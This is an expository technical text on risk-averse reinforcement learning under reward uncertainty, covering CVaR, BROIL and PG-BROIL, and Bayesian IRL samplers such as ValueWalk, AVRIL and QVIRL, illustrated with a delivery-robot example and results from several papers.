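A worst-case planner can use the worst draw for the whole run or take the worst draw separately at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since the robot might plan for lava being terrible at one step and grass being terrible at the next, even though no single draw combines the two. It still worked better in their tests, probably because they had few draws. Suppose each draw has a one-in-ten chance of heavily penalising each of three unfamiliar terrains, independently.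 Only one draw in 1,000 penalises all three, so a small sample will probably miss it, but the step-by-step version needs only one bad draw for each terrain.

Ellis and colleagues used an even simpler rule, which gives very uncertain terrain the lowest allowed weight. The robot needs only one reward function after training, which saves computation in the field. But the result depends on the entropy threshold above which terrain counts as very uncertain. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 would have given grass the same weight as mud, −2, so the robot would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

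More recent work on maxmin does without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a correlation r with a written proxy reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. They optimise for the worst reward with that correlation. Their objective adds up the proxy reward and subtracts a penalty for visiting different situations from the reference policy, with a larger penalty when r is low. If the robot goes somewhere that the reference policy never went, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, so the worst case has no lower limit.

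To prevent excessive caution, Liu and colleagues also tried allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This version had the best worst-case return when the features were right. Its advantage shrank when they tested it against rewards with features it had not been trained on, while the general version's performance hardly changed. It also requires non-negative weights, so the designer must already know which features are good, and the delivery robot's designer doesn't know whether wet floor is. There is also no principled way to choose r, which Liu and colleagues set by trying several values in each environment.

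### Averaging the worst part of the distribution

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that uses the probabilities of the draws but still focuses on the bad ones. For a return X with a continuous distribution,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

the average return in the worst 1 − α of the distribution. At α = 0, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

VaR ignores outcomes beyond its cutoff, and Brown and colleagues give two more reasons for optimising CVaR instead. VaR is not a *coherent* risk measure, which means, among other things, that the measured risk of two combined positions can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. CVaR is concave in the policy's returns, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. CVaR is also never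 higher than VaR, so a policy with an acceptable CVaR has an acceptable VaR too.

The definition above can fail for a finite list of draws, because a whole draw may sit on the boundary of the tail. The direct route's five returns are −0.2, 1.6, 5, 6.2 and 6.4. At α = 0.7, the tail should contain 30 percent of the probability, which is one and a half draws. VaR is 1.6, but averaging every return at or below 1.6 gives 0.7, and that average covers 40 percent of the probability. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, who work on optimisation in finance, corrects this:

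CVaR_α(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

The variable σ is a trial threshold. Raising it increases the first term but also the penalty for returns below it. At σ = 1.6, only the return of −0.2 is below the threshold. It is 1.8 below and has probability 0.2, so the formula gives 1.6 − 0.2 × 1.8/0.3 = 0.4, which is the correct average of one draw at −0.2 and half a draw at 1.6. At σ = −0.2 the formula gives −0.2, and at σ = 5 it gives −0.73, so the maximum is 0.4. The best threshold is always one of the returns in the list, so a program can try them all.

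The *entropic risk measure* is a smooth alternative to CVaR:

−τ log E[exp(−X/τ)].

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that this formula links several rules engineers use to train language models on human feedback. Its value approaches the mean of X as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks. If X has a normal distribution, the value equals the mean minus variance/(2τ).

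The variance version is easy to compute but can be too pessimistic. At τ = 0.5, it scores the direct route at 3.8 − 6.96 ≈ −3.2, well below the worst of the five returns, while the exact formula gives 0.6. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for samples of three to ten reward models, which are too small to estimate the finer shape of the distribution, but suggest CVaR when the distribution has heavy tails. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent. With thousands of MCMC draws, a designer has little reason to use the variance version, which also penalises a policy for draws in which it does unusually well.

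### BROIL

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL) maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR:

λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ].

Here ψ is the policy's performance, for example its return, under a random draw from the posterior. BROIL optimises the mean return at λ = 1 and only the tail, measured by CVaR, at λ = 0. By choosing a value in between, the designer accepts losing up to λ/(1 − λ) units of CVaR for one more unit of mean return.

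For the robot, take α = 0.8, so that the tail is exactly the worst of the five draws.

| Policy | Mean return | CVaR | BROIL objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 3.8 | −0.2 | 4λ − 0.2 |
| Detour | 3.04 | 2.4 | 0.64λ + 2.4 |

The two objectives are equal at λ = 2.6/3.36 = 0.77. BROIL chooses the detour below that value and the direct route above it. The direct route has a mean return 0.76 higher than the detour's and a CVaR 2.6 lower, so the designer should choose it only if a unit of mean return is worth at least 3.4 units of CVaR.

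A robot with only two routes can compare them directly. In a larger problem there are far too many policies to list, and Brown and colleagues use a linear program. Its main variables are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. If draw i has probability pᵢ and reward function Rᵢ, the policy's performance under it is

ψᵢ = Σₛ,ₐ u(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) − cᵢ,

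where cᵢ is a reference value, which is zero if the designer cares about the return itself. With linear rewards, the sum is the familiar wᵢ·Φ. The program chooses u, σ and one shortfall zᵢ for each draw to maximise

λ Σᵢ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

under these constraints:

- zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every draw. Since the objective penalises zᵢ, the solver makes it as small as it can. This makes it equal to max(0, σ − ψᵢ), the shortfall in the CVaR formula.
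- Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a) for every state s′, where p₀ is the probability of starting there. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states.
- u(s, a) ≥ 0, because no policy can visit a state a negative number of times.

Every term is linear, so a standard solver finds the best policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u(s, b) over all actions b. The program in the paper's appendix mistakenly adds the shortfall term instead of subtracting it, which would let the solver increase the objective without limit by raising zᵢ.

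BROIL's linear program took an average of 119 seconds to solve for a 60×60 gridworld on a laptop. Brown and colleagues compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method in a gridworld of similar size, but that method addressed a different problem, randomness in the environment. The program needs a list of all the states and their transition probabilities, so it can't plan from camera images.

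### Return, baseline regret or regret

The reference values cᵢ shift every policy's mean equally, so they don't change which policy has the highest mean, but they do affect the tail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning depends on where the features' zero is set, which is usually arbitrary. If the designer subtracts one action's features from those of every action, that action is worth zero under every draw. Any alternative that is worse under even one draw then has a negative worst case, so the robot picks the zero-valued action over it.

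The choice of cᵢ could decide the robot's route. With cᵢ = 0, the detour has the better worst case. Now suppose the designer keeps the same five draws but measures both routes against a demonstrator who takes the direct route. The direct route is then worth 0 under every draw, and the detour falls to −3.8 under (0.6, 0.8), so a fully cautious robot would take the direct route. If the demonstrator took the detour, the robot would take it too.

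Brown and colleagues call this comparison with the demonstrator baseline regret and offer it as an alternative target. It sets cᵢ = wᵢ·Φ_D, where Φ_D is the demonstrator's average feature counts. If Φ_D is exact and the robot can reproduce it, copying those counts gives a baseline regret of zero under every draw, so the best policy at λ = 0 has a CVaR of at least zero. The robot then departs from the demonstrator only when it expects to gain on average even over the tail.

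Features on which the robot matches the demonstrator add no risk, since their contributions cancel:

ψᵢ = wᵢ·(Φ − Φ_D).

If the demonstrator never crossed wet floor, the robot takes on all the risk of an unknown wet-floor weight when it crosses some. If both cross the same amount, that weight does not affect the comparison. Baseline regret is therefore a sensible choice when the demonstrator is competent and careful, but a poor one when the demonstrator habitually crosses puddles, because being cautious then means continuing to cross them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found in preliminary tests that results depended on the reference point. Of the three they tried, the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produced in training worked best, though they expected the best choice to vary between tasks.

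The same linear program can minimise ordinary regret if the designer sets cᵢ = V*(wᵢ), the best value under each draw. This requires solving one planning problem per draw beforehand. The related PAC condition of Bajgar and colleagues in effect limits the VaR of the regret.

### When it helps to choose at random

BROIL's policies can be random, which lowers the robot's worst expected regret here because the two routes do worst under different draws. The direct route's largest regret is 2.6, under (0.6, −0.8), and the detour's is 3.8, under (0.6, 0.8). If the robot takes the direct route with probability q, its expected regrets under these two draws are 2.6q and 3.8(1 − q). These are equal at q = 3.8/6.4 ≈ 0.59, where the worst expected regret is 1.54.

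Mixing the two routes doesn't improve the worst return. The draw (0.6, −0.8) gives both routes their lowest return, −0.2 for the direct route and 2.4 for the detour. If the robot takes the direct route with probability q, its return under that draw is 2.4 − 2.6q, so any chance of taking the direct route lowers the worst return.

This changes when the tail is wide enough to contain two draws, as it is at α = 0.6. Taking the direct route with probability 0.15 then raises the CVaR of the return from 2.40 to 2.49, because the gain under (0.6, 0.8), where the detour's return is also 2.4, outweighs the small loss under (0.6, −0.8).

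These figures are averages over the robot's random choices. On a given day it takes one route, and its regret can still be 2.6 or 3.8. Randomising is reasonable for a robot that makes hundreds of deliveries and can make up for a bad run. If one bad run could injure somebody, the average is the wrong measure, and the designer should either restrict the search to policies that do not randomise or remove the dangerous option.

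### A worn machine and an unfamiliar red cell

Brown and colleagues tested the linear program on two small problems. In the first, a factory decides whether to replace a machine's parts at each of four stages of wear. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but it has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 samples from a prior over the costs. They set α = 0.99.

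At λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. As λ fell, it became more likely to replace them. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Brown and colleagues report large improvements in CVaR for small losses in mean return.

The second problem was a gridworld with white cells, red cells and an exit. One demonstration went to the exit through white cells only. It showed some preference for white over red, but not how bad red was or what to do in the top right corner, where a shortcut to the exit crossed red cells. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions using Bayesian IRL, with β = 10 and α = 0.95.

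With baseline regret as the target and λ = 0, the policy avoided red cells completely, and it took more shortcuts as λ increased. With absolute return as the target and λ = 0, it crossed one red cell because a long detour through white cells was also risky. Some sampled reward functions penalized white cells too, and red cells only slightly more. Baseline regret reduces this risk because the demonstrator also crossed white cells.

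BROIL had a better mean and a better CVaR than two earlier methods. One of them, maximum entropy IRL, matches the demonstrator's feature counts while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. The other, Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning, guards against the worst possible difference from those counts. The comparison favours BROIL because Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior draws that BROIL had used for optimisation. BROIL finds the exact optimum for those draws, so no other policy can score higher on the objective it maximises. The results show what kinds of behaviour BROIL produces, but not whether they are good under a true reward.

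### Training the policy by reinforcement learning

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous actions and unknown dynamics. This version, PG-BROIL, repeats five steps.

1. Run the current policy several times in the environment.
2. Score these runs under every draw, and average to get the policy's return vᵢ under draw i.
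3. Find the tail threshold σ by trying each vᵢ in the CVaR formula.
4. Give draw i the weight gᵢ = pᵢ[λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)] if vᵢ is at or below σ, and gᵢ = pᵢλ otherwise.
5. Make actions more likely if they do better than the policy's average under the weighted draws, and less likely if they do worse.

The last step uses the *advantage* Aᵢ(s, a), which is how much better action a is in state s than the policy's usual behaviour under draw i. The update to the policy's parameters follows

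Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Σᵢ gᵢAᵢ(sₜ, aₜ),

averaged over the runs. Scoring the runs under many draws takes extra computation but no extra runs.

Suppose the robot currently takes the direct route, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.8. The worst draw, (0.6, −0.8), gets a weight of 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5/0.2) = 0.6, and each of the others gets 0.1. The weighted sum of the five draws is (0.68, −0.40). The direct route is worth 1.8 under that reward and the detour is worth 2.7, so the update moves the policy towards the detour. The plain mean, (0.76, 0), would have kept the policy on the direct route.

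Advantages are linear in the reward, so the designer can combine the draws like this and compute the update for one weighted reward. Using 2,000 draws instead of 20 then adds only some multiplications. But the weighted reward changes whenever the policy's worst draws change, so any network that estimates its advantages has to be trained further each time. Training one estimator per feature avoids this problem.

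The rule in step 4 needs a small correction for finite samples. With 20 equally likely draws and α = 0.95, the lowest and second-lowest returns both maximise the CVaR formula. If the program selects the second-lowest as σ, both draws get the full tail weight, and the tail counts twice as much as it should. The correction gives the draw whose return equals σ only the weight still needed to fill the tail.

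Javed and colleagues first tried PG-BROIL with hand-written priors. In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region. Crossing gave an expected bonus of 5 but carried a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 500. At high λ the robot drove straight through, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low λ it went around almost all of it. Yet the policy trained at λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Since λ = 0 optimises CVaR alone, the lower CVaR must be a failure of training.

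Javed and colleagues attribute the instability near λ = 0 to the sharp cutoff at σ. When only the tail counts, a small change in the policy can put different draws in the tail and reverse the direction of the update. For example, a robot minimising its worst regret would train on (0.6, −0.8) when its probability of taking the direct route was above 0.59, and on (0.6, 0.8) when that probability was below 0.59. They also tried the entropic risk measure, which has no cutoff, and got similar results.

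### Learning from three or five preferences

The more demanding tests used Bayesian REX to infer the rewards from a few ranked demonstrations. In TrashBot, a simulated robot picks up trash in a white area with a grey border. One of the researchers controlled the robot by hand to produce three pairs of runs, then ranked the two runs in each pair. The reward had three features: being in the grey area, being in the white area and picking up trash.

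In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves to a target. The rewards came from five preferences, and no demonstration entered a red region whose value was unknown. During training and testing, Javed and colleagues moved the target so that the red region was sometimes in the way.

| Method | TrashBot: pieces of trash | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in red | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
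| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Risk-averse GAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Best-fitting single reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The most useful comparison is with the policy optimized for the mean reward, since both policies start from a Bayesian REX posterior. PG-BROIL collected five times as much trash. Javed and colleagues explain that the mean reward was about as high for being in the white area as for picking up trash, so the robot had little incentive to do more than stay there. Some posterior draws gave the white area a negative weight and rewarded only trash collection.

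But the trash was always in the white area, so the best policy for the mean reward would also collect it. The low score of 1.6 suggests that reinforcement learning had not found a good policy for that reward in the available training time. Part of PG-BROIL's advantage in TrashBot may be that its reward was easier to learn from, which is useful but has little to do with caution. An appendix table gives different figures for PG-BROIL after the same amount of training, 9.2 pieces of trash and 2.0 steps in grey, so the near-perfect avoidance of grey may not be typical.

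Reacher is a better test of caution. The preferences contained no information about the red region, and its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the draws. The mean reward gave the region a positive weight, probably because there were few draws, since the exact posterior mean would be zero under a symmetric prior. Even a weight of zero would give the arm no reason to go around the region. PG-BROIL kept the arm out because some draws gave the region a negative weight. Both policies spent about the same time at the target, given standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps.

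A third test used the Atari game Boxing. It used three preferences, and the features were hitting the opponent, being hit and staying away. The mean reward put a high weight on landing punches and did not account for the risk of standing close to the opponent. PG-BROIL won by an average of 23.9 points, while none of the other five methods averaged more than 1.7.

These are large effects, but the tests had only two or three features, all hand-written and relevant to the task. They don't show that PG-BROIL would work with the 64 learned features of the earlier Atari experiments, which might not include one for the danger. Reacher and Boxing also used only three training seeds each. In TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues reported the best of the λ values they tried, which nobody could have identified without the true score. The reported values were 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and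 0.3 for Boxing, so there is no obvious default.

### Setting α, λ and the number of draws

The designer should choose α first, so that 1 − α is the share of plausible rewards that deserves special protection. Values from 0.9 to 0.99 are usual. In Javed and colleagues' experiments, values of 0.8 or less produced much the same behaviour as optimising the mean. This can happen because lowering α brings more draws into the tail. For the robot, α = 0.2 puts four of the five draws in the tail, and the direct route is best at every λ. If α is very high, the policy depends on a few strange draws.

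To choose λ, it helps to compute policies at several values between 0 and 1 and plot each policy's mean return against its CVaR. Often the first step down from λ = 1 raises CVaR a lot while lowering mean return only a little, and later steps gain less. Where the plot shows a large change between neighboring values of λ, the designer should watch both policies run and decide whether the extra safety justifies the lost performance. With reinforcement learning, each λ requires its own training run, and it is best to avoid values very close to 0, because a policy trained at λ = 0.1 or 0.2 may well have a better CVaR than one trained at 0.

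The number of draws deserves more attention than it got in the PG-BROIL experiments. Javed and colleagues ran the sampler for 20,000 steps but kept only 20 draws. At α = 0.95, the sample's tail contains a single draw, and with λ = 0.8, as in TrashBot, that draw supplies 24 percent of the weight in each update. Even if the 20 draws were independent, there would be a 36 percent chance that none fell in the true worst 5 percent for a given policy.

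If returns are roughly normal across the posterior, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many draws at α = 0.95 and about 21 times as many at α = 0.99. A reasonable minimum is 100 effective draws in the tail, which means 2,000 in total at α = 0.95 and 10,000 at α = 0.99. BROIL's gridworld test had 100 draws in the tail, before allowing for correlation between them, and its machine test had 20.

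The CVaR that the optimiser reports will still tend to look too good, as the lowest of many regret bounds does, so the designer should score the finished policy on draws from a new chain. If the CVaR drops a lot, the policy has overfitted the first set of draws and should be trained again with more. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly scores both mean and CVaR policies on draws from a separate, more exact sampler.

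## Comparing Markov chain sampling with cheaper approximations

A safety bound or a risk-averse policy depends on the worst few percent of the posterior, the part that an approximation that uses little computation is most likely to distort. Such an approximation can get the mean reward nearly right, and so produce a good ordinary policy, while getting VaR and CVaR badly wrong. A designer who needs only the mean can therefore accept a much rougher method than one who needs the tail.

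### ValueWalk: Q-values first, then rewards

When PolicyWalk proposes a new reward, it may have to plan before it can compute the Q-values in the likelihood. ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids planning by proposing the Q-values and computing the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b).

This is the definition of Q* rearranged. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one subtraction for each state and action, while the reverse requires finding the best behaviour for all later steps. For example, suppose moving forward in a corridor has a Q-value of 5, and the best action in the next cell also has a Q-value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the reward for moving forward is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5.

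Each step of the chain works as follows.

1. Propose a Q-value for every action in every state.
2. Compute the rewards with the formula above.
3. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrated actions from the Q-values, and the prior probability of the rewards.
4. Multiply the two by a correction factor, then accept or reject the Q-values and rewards together.

The correction is needed because the prior is a density over rewards, while the chain moves through Q-values. The correction equals det(I − γP̄), where P̄ holds the probabilities of moving between state–action pairs when the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to the samples. They could use the No-U-Turn Sampler because softening the maximum gives the whole calculation a gradient.

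They measured how many seconds each sampler needed per effective draw in gridworlds of three sizes.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, using the gradient makes PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and ValueWalk, which avoids planning, is another 24 times faster. The 2,000 effective draws recommended earlier for a CVaR at α = 0.95 would take ValueWalk 26 minutes and the original PolicyWalk almost six days. In the smallest gridworld, the draws from the two methods did not differ significantly, as expected for samplers with the same target.

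ValueWalk suits problems where every state has its own reward. It suits the robot poorly, because the robot's reward depends on only two weights. In a gridworld with 144 states, ValueWalk must propose at least 144 values, and almost any choice of them implies rewards that two weights could not produce. PolicyWalk suits the robot better because it proposes the weights directly.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that outputs Q-values, and computes rewards only at selected states and actions. Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks, including Lunar Lander. ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a variational method, to come close to the expert's performance, but it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

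### AVRIL and QVIRL: fitting a normal distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, usually normal ones, and an optimiser adjusts the means and variances to fit the posterior closely. Drawing samples from the fitted distribution then takes very little compute, but its shape is limited to those the family allows. In a 3×3 gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues found that the posterior for a hazardous cell's reward was strongly skewed, which no normal distribution can reproduce.

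AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) trains one network to output a mean and a variance for each reward, and another to output a single estimate of each Q-value. A term with strength λ favours reward distributions that give high density to the rewards implied by the Q-values. A normal distribution gives a point the highest density when it is centred there and very narrow, so this term pushes the variances towards zero. The true posterior is wider because many sets of Q-values fit the demonstrations.

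The results are very sensitive to λ. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 3×3 gridworld in which the posterior standard deviations of the rewards should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.1, the posterior essentially reverted to the prior. With λ = 0.2, five of the nine standard deviations fell below 0.2, and with λ = 0.5, eight fell below 0.001.

That paper's own method, QVIRL, fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, plus a short list of numbers that determines how strongly that Q-value is correlated with the others. The correlations matter because adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the predicted actions unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between those Q-values.

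The rewards follow from the same formula that ValueWalk uses. The maximum of several normal variables is not itself normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable of approximately the same mean and variance, combining the actions two at a time. Training then minimises

−Σ log p(a | s) + KL(fitted rewards ‖ prior),

where p(a | s) is the demonstrated action's average probability under the fitted distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fitted rewards have moved from the prior. Training took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core for every task except Atari.

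### Accurate intervals with an inaccurate tail

The QVIRL study, from August 2026, compared the three methods on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. The learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each from a demonstrator with β = 2. The study used 5,000 ValueWalk draws as the reference posterior, and set λ so that AVRIL matched ValueWalk as closely as possible on ten other gridworlds.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
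|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |

AVRIL is clearly overconfident. QVIRL's 90 percent coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the true rewards were drawn from the prior, a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have had 90 percent coverage, with an average log density of about −2.52. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so the posterior for a typical state is close to the prior.

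Comparing the policies is a stricter test. For each method, the researchers computed one policy that maximises the mean return and one that maximises CVaR over the worst 10 percent. They then scored all the policies on ValueWalk's posterior. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the optimal policy, both under the true reward. Averages over the posterior can therefore exceed 100.

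| Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean over the posterior | CVaR over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

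With ValueWalk, optimising CVaR raised the tail return by 2.2 and lowered the mean by 4.4, a loss of two units of mean for each unit of tail gained. With QVIRL, it raised the tail return by 0.7 and lowered the mean by 16.8, a loss of 24 units for each unit gained. The standard errors of these CVaR figures are between 2.3 and 3.9, so neither gain in the tail is clearly different from zero, but QVIRL's loss in the mean is clearly different from zero. QVIRL's cautious policy gave up return to guard against reward functions that matter little in ValueWalk's tail. However, ValueWalk has an advantage in this comparison because its policies were optimised for the same posterior used for scoring.

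QVIRL can have accurate intervals for each state but a poor tail for whole policies, because a policy's return adds up rewards from many states and its tail depends on how those rewards vary together. Suppose a route crosses ten cells, each with a reward whose posterior standard deviation is 1. Each cell's 90 percent interval is the same however the rewards are correlated. If the rewards vary independently, the return has a standard deviation of 3.2, and its 5th percentile is 5.2 below the mean. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 10 and the 5th percentile is 16.4 below the mean.

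QVIRL's training objective may also contribute. Standard variational inference averages the log probability of each demonstrated action over the fitted distribution, whereas QVIRL takes the log of the average probability. If half of the distribution gives an action a probability of 0.98 and the other half gives it 0.02, the standard objective is −1.97 and QVIRL's is −0.69. QVIRL therefore puts a smaller penalty on Q-values that contradict the demonstrations, so the tail of its distribution could include reward functions that ValueWalk would seldom draw.

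The policy that maximised mean return under AVRIL's posterior did worse than acting at random. The paper says that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but AVRIL's mean return rose from 5.4 to 27.1. Such a policy can have a very low mean return under ValueWalk's posterior, so AVRIL's errors are not confined to the tail.

The last row of the table shows that caution can rule out the policy that is best under the true reward. That policy has a CVaR of −4.1, far below those of the ValueWalk and QVIRL policies, because it enters states that no demonstration covered. When the demonstrations are few, even a nearly exact posterior gives the best policy a low CVaR.

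QVIRL produces sensible caution when the uncertainty is concentrated in one place. In a small gridworld with one cell of unknown reward, going through that cell had a Q-value of 8.0 under the mean reward, compared with 5.2 for going around. Subtracting two standard deviations from the uncertain reward lowered the value of going through to 2.7, so the cautious policy went around.

QVIRL's uncertainty also worked well for choosing which demonstrations to request. In the gridworlds, demonstrations requested with QVIRL improved the policy almost as quickly as those requested with ValueWalk, while the policy learned with AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations.

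### QVIRL on Atari images

Of the three types of method, only variational ones have been practical for learning from raw images. The QVIRL study used 20 near-optimal demonstrations each of Pong and Space Invaders, and trained the image encoder together with the posterior. IQ-Learn, the strongest method in the study's comparison, learns a single set of Q-values.

| Method | Pong, score | Space Invaders, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
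|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

QVIRL scored about as well as IQ-Learn and took about 90 minutes to train on Pong and 7 hours on Space Invaders, using one graphics processor. It also predicted held-out expert actions much better than the other methods. But each game has six actions, so guessing uniformly would give a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the reported figures are averages per action, QVIRL is still overconfident. It may play well anyway because several actions often lead to the same result.

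The paper calls QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Bayesian REX also learned from Atari images, but it used ranked runs and froze the encoder before sampling. The QVIRL experiments measured scores and action predictions but did not compare QVIRL's posterior with a reference posterior, so they provide no evidence that a VaR or CVaR computed from QVIRL would be accurate on Atari.

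### What ensembles and dropout measure

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. Suppose the delivery robot's designer uses gradient descent to fit several linear rewards to the supervisor's first ranking. The two ranked runs differ only in deliveries, so training changes only w₁, and each member keeps its random starting value of w₂, the wet-floor weight. These starting values act as a prior, and their spread correctly shows that w₂ is unknown. But with only five members, there is a one in 16 chance that all five will agree on the sign of w₂ by accident.

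Dropout requires only one network. The program randomly switches off some of its units during training, and keeps doing so at test time to get a range of predictions. If it drops each term of w·Φ with probability one half and doubles the terms it keeps, the variance of the predicted return is

Σᵢ (wᵢΦᵢ)².

This formula depends on the amount of data only through the fitted weights. Among weights of unit length, (1, 0) fits the robot's ranking best. With these weights, dropout gives the direct route, which has Φ = (5, 4), a standard deviation of 5, all of it from deliveries. But the ranking provides evidence about deliveries and none about wet floor, so the uncertainty should come from wet floor instead.

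Brown and colleagues compared an ensemble and dropout with Bayesian REX on five Atari games. The ensemble had five T-REX networks, each trained from a different starting point on different snippets of the ranked runs. For dropout, they sampled 50 patterns of switched-off weights in the last layer. They first trained policies on the learned rewards. For Bayesian REX, the table shows the better of the mean-reward and MAP-reward policies.

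| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

Bayesian REX was the most consistent, though dropout did much better on Beam Rider and the ensemble did slightly better on two games. Brown and colleagues also tested whether each method's tail, the 5th percentile, could identify the idle policy. Each entry below gives the idle policy's tail, followed by the lowest tail among the four playing policies, A to D. The tail is useful if the idle policy's value is the lower of the two. The units differ between methods.

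| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557; 7.9 | −5,644; −304 | −3,386; −1.5 |
| Breakout | 1.0; 0.5 | −95,987; −2,140 | 3,912; 5.2 |
| Enduro | −32; 48 | −3,876; −157 | 850; 398 |
| Seaquest | 843; 11 | −28,210; −889 | 10,479; 50 |
| Space Invaders | 3.8; 20.6 | −312; −137 | −8.6; 0.8 |

The ensemble ranked the idle policy below all four playing policies in every game, while Bayesian REX did so in three games and dropout in two. Judged by this test alone, the ensemble was the best of the three methods.

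But the ensemble often seems to have penalised long runs rather than idling. In Breakout, its mean return works out at about −0.39 per step both for the idle policy and for a policy that scored 389 points. It rated the 389-point policy far below policy A, which scored 1.8. In Seaquest, it ranked A above the three better policies, and favouring short runs in this way may explain why the agent trained on its reward scored zero. In Space Invaders, the tail of its return distribution ranked the two highest-scoring policies below the idle one.

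Dropout had the opposite weakness. It ranked A to D correctly by both mean and tail in all five games, which neither of the other methods did. But it gave the idle policy the highest mean and tail in Breakout and Seaquest, and rated idling above A to D in Enduro. Testing dropout only on policies that actively played would not have revealed this problem.

The tails are not fully comparable, because the ensemble's tail includes chance differences between runs. Brown and colleagues subtracted each network's average return for policy A, so A has the same average return under all five networks. A's tail in Beam Rider was still −119.5, which can only come from variation between runs. Bayesian REX removes most of that variation by averaging a policy's feature counts before computing the tail. The Breakout idle runs also differed in length, with 7,000 steps for Bayesian REX and 99,994 for the others.

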